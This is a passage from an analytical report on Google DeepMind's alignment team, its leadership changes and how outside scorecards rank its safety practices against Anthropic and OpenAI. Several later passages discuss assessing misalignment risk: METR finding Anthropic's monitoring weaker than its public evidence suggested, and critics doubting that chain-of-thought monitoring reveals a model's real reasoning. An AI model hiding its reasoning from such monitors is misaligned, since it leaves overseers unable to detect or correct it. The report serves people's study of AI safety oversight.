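ASAT has long had a strong base in London, but it also hires in San Francisco. If the people who shape Gemini are increasingly in California, ASAT's researchers there may find it easier to change the model. Their colleagues in London could find it harder to hear about decisions early, and the eight-hour time difference leaves little overlap between their working days.

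The change also affects what happens to an objection after Dragan passes it up. Before August it could reach Hassabis, who had founded a laboratory with AGI in mind and had been keen to recruit her. He could have taken the team's side with Pichai or settled the matter himself. As chair, he advises Kavukcuoglu and Pichai but no longer runs the organization, so there is one fewer person between Dragan and Pichai who could block an objection or back it. This matters less if Peers is right that Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory in practice.

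How much the team loses depends on Kavukcuoglu, who has only a short record in the new job. In late August, three weeks after he took over, the press reported that the AI responsibility team would move from the laboratory to global affairs. DIGITIMES described the move as part of a wider reorganization planned for early September. The Wall Street Journal had reviewed the internal email announcing it, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026).

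Google restricted the first release of Gemini 4 Argon that September on safety grounds, and Kavukcuoglu publicly defended the decision. The long safety report on the model followed in October. He evidently did not take over intending to remove safety work from launches. But the responsibility team's move and much of the work on Argon were probably under way before he took over, so neither is strong evidence of his own priorities.

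Farquhar and Shah wrote in July that ASAT had "significant leadership support", but didn't name the leaders. Hassabis, one of the most likely candidates, gave up day-to-day control in August. Shane Legg, DeepMind's other remaining co-founder, was the team's executive sponsor in 2024. Since August, Google has not said publicly whether he still is, or whom the alignment researchers now report to. Pichai and Hassabis didn't mention Legg or any safety team in their messages to staff.

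## How outsiders rank Google DeepMind against its rivals

Google DeepMind has ranked third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, in every edition of the best-known comparison of AI companies' safety practices since July 2025. Much of its gap with Anthropic has little to do with alignment research.

### The AI Safety Index

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a questionnaire, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded the companies in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall grade for each company. It used the American university scale, on which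 a C is worth 2.0 and a B 3.0.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C overall, but OpenAI narrowly missed a C+ and Google DeepMind narrowly avoided a C-.

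When the domain grades are converted back into points, Google DeepMind trails Anthropic by 1.3 points in governance, 0.7 in current harms, 0.7 in safety frameworks, 0.6 in information sharing and 0.3 in existential safety. Governance, which covers a company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers, accounts for more than a third of the gap. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses a growing share of its board. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary for-profit company. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish their whistleblowing policies, while Google publishes only a general code of conduct. These differences could matter a great deal when safety conflicts with profit, but Google's alignment researchers can't do much about them.

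The reviewers also found it unclear who at Google can halt a deployment without the agreement of top executives. Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum that approves models, but it is still unclear whether the forum could defy Pichai. The reviewers saw a gap between Hassabis's public statements about risk and Google's political conduct, calling the company "largely uncooperative on policy". They praised Google DeepMind for matching security measures to risks in its framework and for watermarking AI output.

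No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, the domain closest to alignment. The institute found that none of the three leading companies had an explicit strategy for keeping AGI under control. Its evidence on Google DeepMind included ASAT's long 2025 plan, which it described as a detailed technical report on a research agenda. It is fair to distinguish such an agenda from a company strategy, since a research team's plan doesn't commit Google's executives to anything.

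The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its *AI Safety Index* in November 2024. Hardin (2025) reported the following July that Google DeepMind had fallen behind OpenAI. In the December edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), Anthropic had the best score in every domain. Google DeepMind got a C, the same grade as in July, while OpenAI's grade fell from a C+. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "jarring" that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely.

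### How the panel reaches a grade

One of the six indicators under risk assessment is whether outsiders test a model before release. Google told the Future of Life Institute that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. The longest continuous access any tester had was between two and three weeks. Testers used a version without the filters relevant to their subject, and could send more requests than ordinary customers. Google paid them and said the payment didn't depend on their conclusions. It published its own summary of their findings and had the final say over what the summary included.

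OpenAI gave its testers deeper access, including to models it hadn't trained to refuse harmful requests, and let some testers publish their own findings. But OpenAI's staff were already using its model widely before outsiders finished testing it. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic named only one outside tester, the British government's AI Security Institute, which could publish its own account after Anthropic reviewed it.

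A reviewer considers all this alongside the other five indicators and gives each company a letter grade. The institute's guide describes a C as partial assessment with little external input, and a B as robust assessment with limited external review. It has no formula for how much outside testing should count. Suppose three reviewers gave Google DeepMind a B-, a C+ and a C. Their average would be (2.7 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 3 ≈ 2.33, which is a C+, the grade all three companies received. If the last reviewer had given a D instead, the average would have been 2.0, a C.

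One reviewer can move a domain grade. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the panel disagreed. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their scores, because a strict reviewer is likely to mark every company down.

### AI Lab Watch and SaferAI

Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch by listing things a company could do to prevent an AI catastrophe, then using public information to score each company on whether it did them. Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning, meaning preparation for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety proves hard. Anthropic got 14% and OpenAI 0%. But Google DeepMind got 13% for sharing information about risks, behind Anthropic's 35% and OpenAI's 32%.

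Google DeepMind also came last of the three on preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse. Stein-Perlman gave it 4%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 9%. It came first on preparing to protect its model weights from the most capable state hackers, but scored only 5%. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so these scores predate Gemini 3 Pro and don't show what has changed since.

SaferAI, a risk management non-profit, rates companies' published policies for identifying and reducing risks. In its 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. Google DeepMind's score had fallen since October 2024, when it was ahead of OpenAI. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, so these figures may be out of date.

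Google DeepMind's 20% in the SaferAI ratings is a poor mark, but low marks are normal in assessments of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies with established risk management practice. It calculated that a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would still score only 54%, three times the median.

The three scorecards overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Future of Life Institute takes its safety framework indicators from SaferAI and much of its list of research papers from AI Lab Watch.

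### Promises, documents and conduct

All three scorecards depend on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true. It also says it has trouble distinguishing a company that does little from one that discloses little. That is a serious problem for judging Google DeepMind, which seldom publishes its practical safety work.

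In an older exercise, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence graded companies' answers to the British government about their safety policies and gave Google DeepMind 75%. It took off marks mainly because Google was still preparing its policy on scaling up models responsibly. Google filled that gap by publishing the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, so the document could raise its grade whether or not it changed how anyone at the company worked.

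Some of the AI Safety Index's indicators measure conduct even less directly. Under information sharing, a company can earn credit for signing the Seoul commitments, endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, and filling in the institute's questionnaire. A company that carefully controls a dangerous model but disagrees with the institute about policy would lose marks here.

The questionnaire has a similar weakness. Google reported that it had fully implemented its safety framework, Anthropic said it had substantially implemented its own, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. Google looks best on this question, but a framework is easier to implement fully if it commits the company to less.

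Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) relayed the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated their promises to pause. Successive versions of Google's framework do show the wording becoming weaker. But they don't show whether anyone at Google would have obeyed the earlier wording, so they can't establish whether the company became less likely to pause.

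Other indicators do measure results, such as how models perform on safety benchmarks and how companies respond when their products cause harm, but these mostly concern current products. For example, lawsuits over deaths and self-harm linked to the Character.ai chatbot counted against Google DeepMind in the reviewers' assessment. Such cases are a good reason to mark a company down, but they are weak evidence of how it treats its alignment researchers.

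Alignment research itself counts for very little of the overall score. It is one of four indicators in one of six domains. If reviewers weighted the four indicators equally, it would make up 1/24 of the overall score, or about 4%, so Google DeepMind could double its alignment research and its score would barely change.

### Shah's favourite scorecard

Shah told 80,000 Hours that he believed at least some of AI Lab Watch's conclusions, "which is usually not true of other scorecards". He admired Stein-Perlman's attention to detail and thought details mattered because the right action for an AI company often depends on facts that a broad survey misses. He hoped companies might one day compete to rank higher on such a scorecard and advertise themselves as the safest. He said running something like it would be one of his top two choices if he had to change careers.

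His reasons are good. A scorecard that covers only catastrophic risks also suits him because his team works on nothing else, while the AI Safety Index includes privacy, watermarking and military contracts as well.

Still, a company's opinion of its critics calls for some caution, because people tend to find critics more perceptive when those critics understand what they are trying to do. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind the highest score for planning, which is one of ASAT's strengths. But it also ranked Google DeepMind last of the three on two other measures, and Stein-Perlman had publicly called the company's framework weak, so Shah was not simply choosing a scorecard favorable to his employer.

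The timing weakens Shah's endorsement more. In December 2025 he spoke as though Stein-Perlman still spent perhaps half his time on the site, but Stein-Perlman had stopped maintaining it three months earlier. Shah may not have known. Still, the scorecard won't be used to grade any more Gemini models, so praising it carries no risk for Google.

He also wanted companies to accept the scorecard as legitimate. That would make it more influential, but its author would then have a reason to avoid conclusions the companies would reject.

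### Papers per person

In a footnote to its February 2025 recruitment notice, Google DeepMind's safety team compared itself with its rivals using what it called a "very dumb baseline". It said it had published about as many papers on AGI safety as Anthropic over 2023 and 2024, and more than OpenAI. Anthropic's safety team was probably substantially larger, and OpenAI's had probably been about the same size as Google's before people began to leave, so Google's team seemed to be the most productive per person.

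The Future of Life Institute has since counted papers relevant to extreme risks, which allows a partial check. The 2026 figures run to the end of May.

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| 2026 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 46 | 28 | 40 |

By this count, Google DeepMind published 24 papers in 2023 and 2024, compared with Anthropic's 18 and OpenAI's 14. That is more favorable to Google DeepMind than its own estimate was. If Anthropic's team was twice as large, Google DeepMind published about 2.7 times as many papers per person. But most of its lead came from 2023. In 2025 Anthropic published more than twice as many papers, so Google DeepMind would have matched its output per person only with a team less than half the size.

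That is possible, because Google was hiring more slowly. Outsiders cannot check, since none of the three companies gave the size of its safety teams in its published answers to the institute's questionnaire. The counts also depend on what qualifies as a paper. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 14 outputs from Google DeepMind, partly because it includes blog posts, some of which had more influence than a typical paper.

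The team acknowledged that a fair comparison would also have to consider quality and unpublished work. Unpublished work has become the larger problem since 2025, because ASAT now puts more effort into getting its methods into Gemini. The evidence suggests that Google DeepMind's alignment researchers were at least as productive as their rivals in 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't show whether that remained true in later years.

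### OpenAI's compute pledge and its dismissals

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be spent over four years. Google has never made a similar pledge. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised compute and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

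OpenAI's pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to the compute the company had in mid-2023. If its total compute later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

This is the best evidence for Shah's view that a company under pressure can get out of its public promises. ASAT, which had no such pledge, reported in early 2025 that none of its projects was short of compute. But OpenAI's pledge named a figure, so reporters could ask whether the company had kept it, which nobody can ask of Google.

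OpenAI's treatment of its safety staff was in the news again in October 2026, too late to be included in the AI Safety Index. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

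Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared. A company may have good reason to punish a leak even when the leaker meant well. Either way, other employees who aren't sure what the rules allow will probably tell evaluators less.

No comparable dismissal at Google DeepMind has become public. That is mildly favourable to Google, though its staff have complained about legal limits on what they can say. Its researchers may also have had fewer chances to get into this kind of trouble, because outside evaluators are less involved in its risk reports.

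### Outside review

On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

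The review was most useful where it covered examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version. After seeing them, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which no scorecard based on public documents could have shown.

There is no public record of an outside body reviewing Google DeepMind's risk reports in similar depth. Google uses outside testers, but testing a model is different from checking whether the company's own tests and conclusions are sound. The Future of Life Institute found no such independent review at any of the nine companies in the evidence it collected up to June 2026. Anthropic has since moved ahead of Google on outside review. Its policy also requires one whenever it heavily redacts a risk report on a sufficiently capable model, and Google's framework has no equivalent requirement.

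A review like METR's might reveal stronger safeguards than Google describes, given how much work its teams leave unpublished, or the same sort of weakness that METR found at Anthropic. Shah favours this kind of scrutiny, so the lack of it reflects either his limited influence over the company or the difficulty of sharing sensitive information.

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028 and to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor will see unredacted documents but will mainly check whether the company has done what its own safety framework requires, which is a fairly easy test for Google because its framework is vague.

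### Independent opinions of the research

People outside Google tend to think better of its safety research than of its safety policies. Campos made this distinction when he explained the low score SaferAI gave the company. The AI Safety Index panel likewise ranked the three leading companies above the rest in existential safety because of their research and support for outside researchers, though it found their plans inadequate.

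Farquhar and Shah write that many of the people ASAT has mentored now work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute. Those employers evidently valued the training, although ASAT chose able people to begin with. Farquhar and Shah also point to work that outsiders have adopted, such as the measure of AI progress behind Epoch AI's capabilities index.

The harshest comments are about whether this kind of research is enough. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, Krueger called AI companies' "lack of progress towards credible AI Safety plans" scandalous. One of the index's reviewers objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention", and because studying a model's internals ignores the circumstances in which people use it. A reviewer also dismissed chain-of-thought monitoring as untrustworthy and said companies promoted it as though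 it revealed a model's real reasoning.

Only part of this objection applies to ASAT. The team has itself given up on fully understanding models' internals, and it trusts written reasoning mainly on hard tasks. Detection can also prevent harm if the monitor blocks an action before it happens. The objection is stronger against a model that causes harm faster than anyone can respond, or whose reasoning nobody can read.

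Krueger's complaint is harder to answer because ASAT agrees with part of it. The team says alignment is the only approach it knows of that might work for very powerful systems, but as of July 2026 it had not published its debate experiments.
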